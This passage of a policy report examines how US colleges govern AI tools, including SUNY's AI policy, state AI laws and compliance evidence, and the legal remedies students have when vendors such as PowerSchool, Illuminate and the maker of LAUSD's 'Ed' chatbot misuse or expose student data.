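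USU also has requirements for retiring AI systems. Retiring a system is easier if the college plans for it from the start, because an aid office that has left two posts vacant may be unable to manage without the chatbot. The college should save the logs of unresolved complaints before asking the vendor to delete everything else.

The greatest risk may come a year after launch, when an update lets the chatbot send reminders and change students' files. The chatbot is then an agent, and its original rating no longer applies. The college should reassess it, starting from the first row of the table, but will do so only if the contract requires the vendor to announce such changes or a staff member notices them.

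### State laws on public agencies' use of AI

State laws can add duties that a campus can't waive, but they don't always cover colleges. A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, meaning those that help make or replace significant decisions in areas such as education, jobs or housing. The law's list of covered bodies includes California State University but not the local districts that run the community colleges. So a system that decided who received emergency grants should appear in the inventory if a Cal State campus used it, but not if a community college did.

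Texas passed two AI laws in 2025. Senate Bill 1964 requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with a public-facing AI system and to assess systems that play a controlling part in important decisions. The chapter of state law it belongs to counts public universities as state agencies. But the broader Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act leaves public colleges out of its definition of a governmental entity. A Texas student could easily assume that the second law's protections apply to her university.

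New York's 2024 law on automated decisions in state government, which legislators narrowed in 2025, mainly concerns employment. The state's AI policy matters more for the financial-aid chatbot, although the policy lacks the force of law.

### Does SUNY's policy change anything?

Hill argues in On EdTech that SUNY's policy constrains almost nothing. Campuses keep their purchasing procedures with some added wording and decide for themselves which systems count as risky, so their current practices will probably comply. He doesn't accuse SUNY of bad faith, and he accepts that the central office might reasonably want to avoid the fights a stricter policy would have caused. He also thinks SUNY is typical. Montana University System's *MUS AI Task Force Recommendations* likewise set out shared principles and minimum expectations for purchasing, teaching and research.

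Hill also criticizes the policy for assuming that a person will review what the AI proposes before anything happens. The policy defines an AI system as one that uses "model inference to formulate options for information or action", which Hill reads as describing software that only makes recommendations. But an agent may take hundreds of small steps that nobody sees. Hill wants policies to distinguish between a person who approves each important action and a person who supervises a system that is already acting.

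If the financial-aid agent sends 1,000 messages a day, checking each one for two minutes would take more than 33 hours, so the aid office would have to check a sample. If 10 of the messages were wrong, an employee who checked 50 at random would miss all 10 mistakes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Under SUNY's principle, a person would still be accountable for those mistakes, even though she would have had little chance of preventing them. The research on human review shows that even people who see every output often fail to correct mistakes.

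Hill is less convincing about the definition. New York State's 2024 policy uses the same phrase, but its definition also includes systems that make "decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which is broad enough to include an agent. If SUNY means the same thing, its policy already applies to agents but lacks rules written for them. The chancellor could add some without another vote, because the trustees authorised him to issue procedures and guidance. California's rules for agents would be a good place to start.

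Hill's third criticism concerns coursework. He cites a Cal State Student Association survey in which 64% of students generally agreed that AI had helped their learning, while 66.8% generally disagreed that their professors taught them to use it effectively. Students said some professors encouraged AI while others punished any sign of it. SUNY's policy allows these differences because it protects experimentation in teaching. Hill would require at least a statement in every syllabus, a common set of categories for AI use, or consistent expectations within each degree programme.

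Faculty bodies argue that the people who teach a subject should decide how students use AI in it. A chatbot that writes code may be a normal tool in an engineering project but defeat the purpose of an introductory programming course. *AI in Action*, a guide from the SUNY advisory council FACT2, makes each campus responsible for its own norms, and SUNY New Paltz told students in a 2025 draft to expect different rules in different courses. In *How to navigate AI adoption* (McLean, 2026), an instructor warns that AI "can't just be implemented one way from the top".

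Many faculty also fear that administrators will leave them out. The SUNY University Faculty Senate's *Resolution Urging SUNY System Administration to Clarify Shared Governance Engagement Expectations* (2026) addresses how campuses write local policies under systemwide ones. It passed by 40 votes to 1, twelve days before the trustees voted, and warns that without clear instructions, campuses may treat consultation as optional or just inform faculty of their decisions. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) goes further and argues that AI should come under the authority of the faculty senate.

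These arguments are strong for coursework but much weaker for student records. A philosophy department may have good reasons to ban a chatbot that the nursing school requires, but no department needs the freedom to let an agent use an administrator's login. A system could therefore set firm rules for data and agents and let faculty set the rules for coursework.

Some faculty are asking for firmer rules. Stony Brook University's *Statement of Principles Guiding Informed and Responsible Adoption and Use*, which its senate adopted four days after the trustees' vote, defends each instructor's right to decline AI tools. It also calls for a risk assessment before the university adopts a tool, a formal review of vendors and a central inventory of the AI systems in use. It tells instructors to state clearly what use of AI they expect, which meets one of Hill's demands.

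### Evidence that campuses comply

It is too early to judge SUNY's policy, because the deadline for campus rules is still weeks away. A count on 1 January could show how many state-operated campuses have published a policy, but not whether anyone follows it. More broadly, EdTech cites a study in which fewer than 40% of institutions had a policy on acceptable uses of AI.

Many employees don't know about existing rules. In a survey that EDUCAUSE, an association for college technology staff, published in January 2026, 94% of the higher-education employees who answered had used AI for work, but only 54% were aware of any policy or guidelines on it. More than half used tools that their institution had not provided, which a purchasing review would not cover. People interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the 94% figure could be too high. Hasan and Mostafa (2026) surveyed 119 students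 and 14 faculty at a public university in North Carolina for *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* and concluded that clearer guidance was necessary. With only 14 faculty, their survey is weak evidence about staff elsewhere.

Published inventories should help outsiders check what a college uses, but they depend on agencies reporting accurately. California's first inventory under its 2023 law listed no high-risk systems, after nearly 200 state bodies reported having none. The news organisation CalMatters questioned that result in 2025, noting that the state's prisons use software to score people's risk of reoffending. Cal State may have had nothing to report, since a chatbot that only answers questions is probably not high-risk. But an official who reads the definition narrowly can leave a system off the list without outsiders knowing.

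An audit could catch such omissions if it were required, but the University System of New Hampshire's *Artificial Intelligence Standard* provides only that audits for bias and security "may be conducted". New York's state comptroller examined AI at four state agencies, none of them a college, and concluded in 2025 that the state's guidance and oversight were inadequate. SUNY's campuses rely partly on that guidance.

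Unions offer another way to check compliance. AFT (2026), the teachers' union, publishes model contract language that includes a right to audit generative AI systems. A union can usually take a contract violation to arbitration, which gives its members a stronger remedy than a campus policy does. But unions bargain for employees, and the agreements AFT highlights mostly protect jobs. An agreement at Eastern Illinois University, for example, rules out layoffs that result directly from generative AI. A student with a complaint about a financial aid chatbot would benefit only if her interests matched the union's.

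Evidence of sanctions is the hardest to find. Suffolk's policy allows for warnings, compulsory training, loss of access to college systems and disciplinary action. Neither Suffolk nor SUNY appears to have published how often a campus has punished someone for putting student data in an unapproved AI tool. Colleges usually keep discipline confidential, so a lack of public cases doesn't mean nobody has been punished, but they could publish yearly totals without naming anyone. The trustees' resolution sets no penalty for a campus that misses the December deadline.

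## What happens when a limit is broken?

When a company misuses a student's data, her school can often stop it within weeks. Penalties and compensation usually take years and depend on a regulator or a lawsuit. The student can't sue under FERPA, so she needs another legal basis.

Most of the large cases so far concern ordinary school databases, not AI. They still matter for AI tools, because a company that stores students' chats has many of the same duties as one that stores their grades.

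### Where a student or parent can complain

Suppose the writing tool leaks the fifteen-year-old's essay about her parents' separation. Her parents would normally complain to the school first. The school can find out what the tool held, tell the company to delete that data and switch the tool off. In New York State, a district must report its findings on such a complaint within 60 days. But the school is investigating its own choice of product, so it has a reason to play down the problem.

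Her parents can also file a FERPA complaint with the US Department of Education within 180 days of learning about the violation. The department mainly investigates the school and can't award the family money. A case normally ends when the school agrees to change its practices. If the company improperly passed on the records, the department can bar the school from giving it more records for at least five years.

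Anyone can report a company to the FTC or a state attorney general. Neither has to act on a report, and the FTC doesn't resolve individual disputes. The FTC also generally has no authority over public schools.

A family in Europe can complain to a data-protection authority, which must tell them about its progress within three months. The authority can act against the school as well as the company. In 2019 Sweden's authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor for using facial recognition to record 22 pupils' attendance. The board had asked for consent, but the authority held that pupils were not free to refuse.

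A private lawsuit can rely on contract, negligence, wiretapping or state privacy law. A lawsuit against a public school can also rely on the constitution, as in the Lawrence monitoring case. Only the school or college can end the vendor's contract. Some agreements, including Microsoft's with the teachers' academy, make this easier.

### Why students can't sue under FERPA

The Supreme Court settled this in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a case about a trainee teacher. A staff member at Gonzaga, a private university in Washington State, overheard someone accuse him of sexual misconduct. She looked into it and gave his name to the state agency that certifies teachers. The university then refused to give him the character reference he needed to become a teacher. A jury awarded him $1,155,000, including $450,000 for violating FERPA.

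The Supreme Court threw out the FERPA part by seven votes to two. Doe had sued under section 1983, a law that lets people enforce federal rights against those acting for a state. The majority held that FERPA gives individuals no such rights. Its privacy provisions bar the Secretary of Education from funding institutions that have a "policy or practice" of releasing records improperly, so they concern an institution's general conduct, not what happened to one student. The majority also noted that Congress had set up an office to handle complaints. The dissenters pointed out that the law repeatedly mentions parents' and students' rights, including in its title.

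The ruling leaves enforcement to the Department of Education, whose main penalty is to withdraw federal money. There is no public record of the department doing so over a FERPA violation in the law's 52 years. It may end funding only if it can't get the institution to comply voluntarily, so a school that breaks the law can keep its money by agreeing to stop. In 2018 the department's inspector general criticised it for a long-standing backlog of complaints.

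### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool sells databases that thousands of schools use to store grades, addresses and health details. *Plaintiff's Original Petition*, filed by the Texas Attorney General, alleges that the company misled schools for years about how well it protected this information.

In December 2024 an attacker got into PowerSchool's systems with the stolen login of an employee at Movate, a contractor. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026) summarises the victims' allegations that PowerSchool did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, and did not encrypt the data. The victims also allege that the attacker took social security numbers, disability records and custody information, and that PowerSchool discovered the breach on 28 December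 and told its customers ten days later.

The court order puts the number of people affected at about 50 million. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* gives a higher count of 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers.

PowerSchool paid a ransom, but the data were not deleted and criminals later used them to extort school districts, according to *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm that represents the victims. In October 2025 a federal judge sentenced Matthew Lane, a college student who had pleaded guilty over the attack, to four years in prison.

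Texas sued PowerSchool in 2025 on behalf of more than 800,000 students and teachers affected by the company's 2024 data breach. North Carolina's attorney general opened an investigation into the loss of data on nearly 4 million people in the state, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Demands Accountability from PowerSchool over 2024 Data Breach*.

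PowerSchool and its majority owner, the investment firm Bain Capital, asked a federal court in California to dismiss the private lawsuits, which the court is handling together. On 18 March 2026, Judge Roger Benitez let most of the claims proceed, including negligence claims against Bain. The victims say that Bain pushed PowerSchool to lay off IT staff and move security work to contractors abroad. Benitez held that an owner who directs such decisions can be liable for the results. He dismissed a claim under California's consumer-privacy law because Bain doesn't collect student data itself.

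Another part of the ruling could help students get around the limit in *Gonzaga*. Benitez held that a negligence claim under New York law can be based on the violation of a federal law that individuals can't enforce directly. The decisions he discussed involved the FTC Act and the health-privacy law HIPAA, not FERPA, and he acknowledged that other courts have disagreed.

A week later he also refused to dismiss several claims against Movate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). School districts are also suing PowerSchool for breaking its contracts with them.

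At this stage Benitez had to assume the victims' allegations were true, so he has not found anyone at fault. Hagens Berman's *PowerSchool Data Breach Class-Action Lawsuit* (2025), another page by victims' lawyers, still listed the case as active in late October 2026. PowerSchool told K-12 Dive that it is still investing in security, but the lawsuits have not yet forced it to change anything.

A different lawsuit over Naviance, PowerSchool's college-planning platform, has gone further. A Chicago student sued in August 2023, alleging that the companies behind it secretly recorded students' communications. In 2025 the judge dismissed his section 1983 civil rights claims against PowerSchool but kept his contract and wiretapping claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Student Advances PowerSchool Suit Over Data Collection* (2025). The defendants agreed in February 2026 to pay $17.25 million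 without admitting wrongdoing, and the final hearing was set for 19 August.

More than 10 million people could share that money, so if all of them claimed, each would get about $1.70 before lawyers' fees. The settlement's other terms may be worth more to them. The Record's *PowerSchool, Chicago Public Schools to settle student data privacy lawsuit* reports that PowerSchool must tell its vendors to delete the students' data and keep other companies' code out of Naviance for two years.

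### The FTC's order against Illuminate

Illuminate Education sells software that tracks students' attendance, grades, behaviour and mental health. It told schools that it protected "your data like it's our own", and its contracts promised encryption.

In December 2021, a hacker accessed the data of 10.1 million students using the login of an employee who had left Illuminate three and a half years earlier. According to the FTC, another company had warned Illuminate about security weaknesses almost two years before the breach. Illuminate stored data in plain text until at least January 2022, and it took nearly two years to notify some districts, which together had more than 380,000 students.

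In November 2025 Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million to the three states that acted first, without admitting or denying their allegations. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) describes how the states divided the money.

| State | Students affected | Payment to the state | Per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3 million | $3.25 million | $1.08 |
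| New York | 1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.00 |
| Connecticut | 28,610 | $150,000 | $5.24 |

Connecticut passed its student-data law in 2016 but had never reached a settlement under it before the Illuminate case. California had not enforced its equivalent law either, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025). California also argued that its medical-privacy law covered Illuminate, because schools could record why a student needed an accommodation. The same argument could apply to an AI tutor that records that a student has dyslexia.

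The FTC proposed its own order in December 2025 and finalised it on 5 June 2026. Illuminate must run a proper security programme, publish a schedule for deleting data and delete whatever it doesn't need. The final version also bars the company from collecting unnecessary data. *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, credits that change partly to EPIC's own comments.

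The order includes no fine and no money for students, since the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Each later violation could cost Illuminate up to $51,744, which gives the company a much stronger reason to keep its promises. But the order became final about four years after the breach, when students who had been in eighth grade were finishing high school.

The FTC can also seek orders that require companies to delete AI models. In 2023 it obtained an order that required Edmodo, an online learning platform, to delete any models or algorithms it had built with data collected from children without proper consent. Deleting the data alone would have left those models unchanged. The order also included a $6 million penalty, which the company could not afford to pay.

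### Los Angeles and "Ed"

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district introduced a chatbot called Ed. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho promoted it as a personal assistant that would have access to each student's grades and attendance and suggest what to do next. The district had agreed to pay the start-up AllHere up to $6 million over five years to build it.

Three months later, AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district switched off the chatbot, Ed, after paying about $3 million for it. Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineer, told the news site The 74 that Ed had put students' personal details into prompts that didn't need them, shared the details with other companies and sent them to servers abroad, against the district's rules. The district's inspector general began an investigation.

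AllHere went bankrupt that summer. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors by inflating the company's revenue. The charges concern harm to investors, not students, and no regulator appears to have penalised anyone over Whiteley's allegations.

Carvalho, the district's superintendent, resigned in June 2026 during an FBI investigation into the project, according to Talk 1200's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026). He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him.

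On 1 September the district surprised parents and the school board by announcing that it had blocked all generative AI on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*). LA Local's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) attributes the block to a new policy on screen time, which suggests that it was not a response to Ed.

Ending a contract protects students only if someone is left to carry out the company's remaining promises. A bankrupt company may have no engineers to delete data, and a district that wants its money back has to wait with the other creditors. A district can prepare by keeping the data on its own systems, or by paying in stages as the product is shown to work.

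### How the routes compare

| Route | Who can start it | Typical time | Remedy | Can the data be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the school or college | The student or a parent | Weeks or months | A correction, or a change of settings or product | Copies held by the school or its vendor |
| FERPA complaint | Whoever holds the FERPA rights | Months or years | The institution agrees to change its practices | Rarely |
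| FTC | Only the FTC, though anyone can report a company | Over four years after the Illuminate breach | A binding order, with fines in some cases | The vendor can be made to delete its copies, and sometimes its models |
| State attorney general | Only the attorney general, though anyone can report a company | Almost four years after the Illuminate breach | Payment to the state and better security | The vendor can be made to delete its copies |
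| European data-protection authority | The person concerned, or a parent | Months or years | Orders and fines | Copies held by the school or vendor |
| Private lawsuit | Anyone with a legal claim | Two and a half years to the Naviance settlement | Damages or a court order | Only if the settlement or order covers deletion |
| Ending the contract | Only the institution | Depends on the contract | No further sharing with the vendor | Only if the vendor still exists and deletes its copies |

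Once a thief has copied data, no remedy can recover them. PowerSchool paid a ransom to try to secure its stolen data, but this failed. Thieves can take less from a company that never collected the data or deleted them early, so the Illuminate order's limits on collection may matter more than its security programme.

The routes also differ in whom they penalize. FTC orders and state settlements fall on vendors, which usually control the product's security and profit from it. FERPA's funding penalty falls on the institution, and much of the money it would lose pays to educate poor and disabled students. That penalty is so harsh that the threat is hard to believe. Smaller penalties on institutions, like the Swedish fine, are easier to use. Colleges can also discipline the employee responsible.

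### Should students be able to sue?

Supporters of a private right to sue can argue that other enforcement has done little. The department has not used FERPA's main penalty, and state student-data laws went unenforced for years. They can also argue that a student who knows her school misused her records shouldn't have to wait for an official to act. Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents and reach parties that regulators have not pursued, such as PowerSchool's owner. Some states already allow these suits, including Illinois, which lets people sue over violations of its school-records law, one of the laws at issue in the Naviance case.

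The main argument against is that public schools would pay with money meant for teaching. A parents' lawsuit in 2023 against the monitoring company Securly shows how large the sums can be. Kuykendall (2023), in *Class-Action Lawsuit Says Securly Collected, Sold Student Location Data*, reports that the parents sought up to $5,000 for each violation of California law. If a district with 10,000 students owed that amount to each of them, the bill would be:

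10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

At $100,000 a year for a teacher's pay and benefits, $50 million would cover 500 teachers for a year, so the students would receive compensation but lose their teachers. Chicago's schools are contributing to the Naviance settlement even though FERPA gives students no right to sue. The majority in *Gonzaga* was concerned instead that courts around the country would interpret the same rules differently.

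The cost argument is much weaker for vendors. Congress or a state could let students sue companies for damages, but sue schools only for court orders and legal costs. Schools might even benefit, since they are often victims too, like the districts suing PowerSchool. Vendors would probably raise their prices, and a right to sue a company like AllHere would be worth little after it collapsed. But court orders would still require a school that ignored a warning to change its practices.

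Vendors' legal position is uncertain under existing law. Four students in Spokane, Washington, are suing Microsoft over data it collects through school products such as Microsoft 365. Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short* reports that the company wants the case dismissed, arguing in part that the students had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

State universities are usually immune from damages claims in federal court, though ordinary school districts usually are not. If Congress added a right to sue to FERPA without addressing this immunity, a student at a private university could claim damages over a leaked chat, but a student at a state university probably could not. Congress could avoid this difference by making state universities give up their immunity as a condition of federal money, as it already does for several civil-rights laws.
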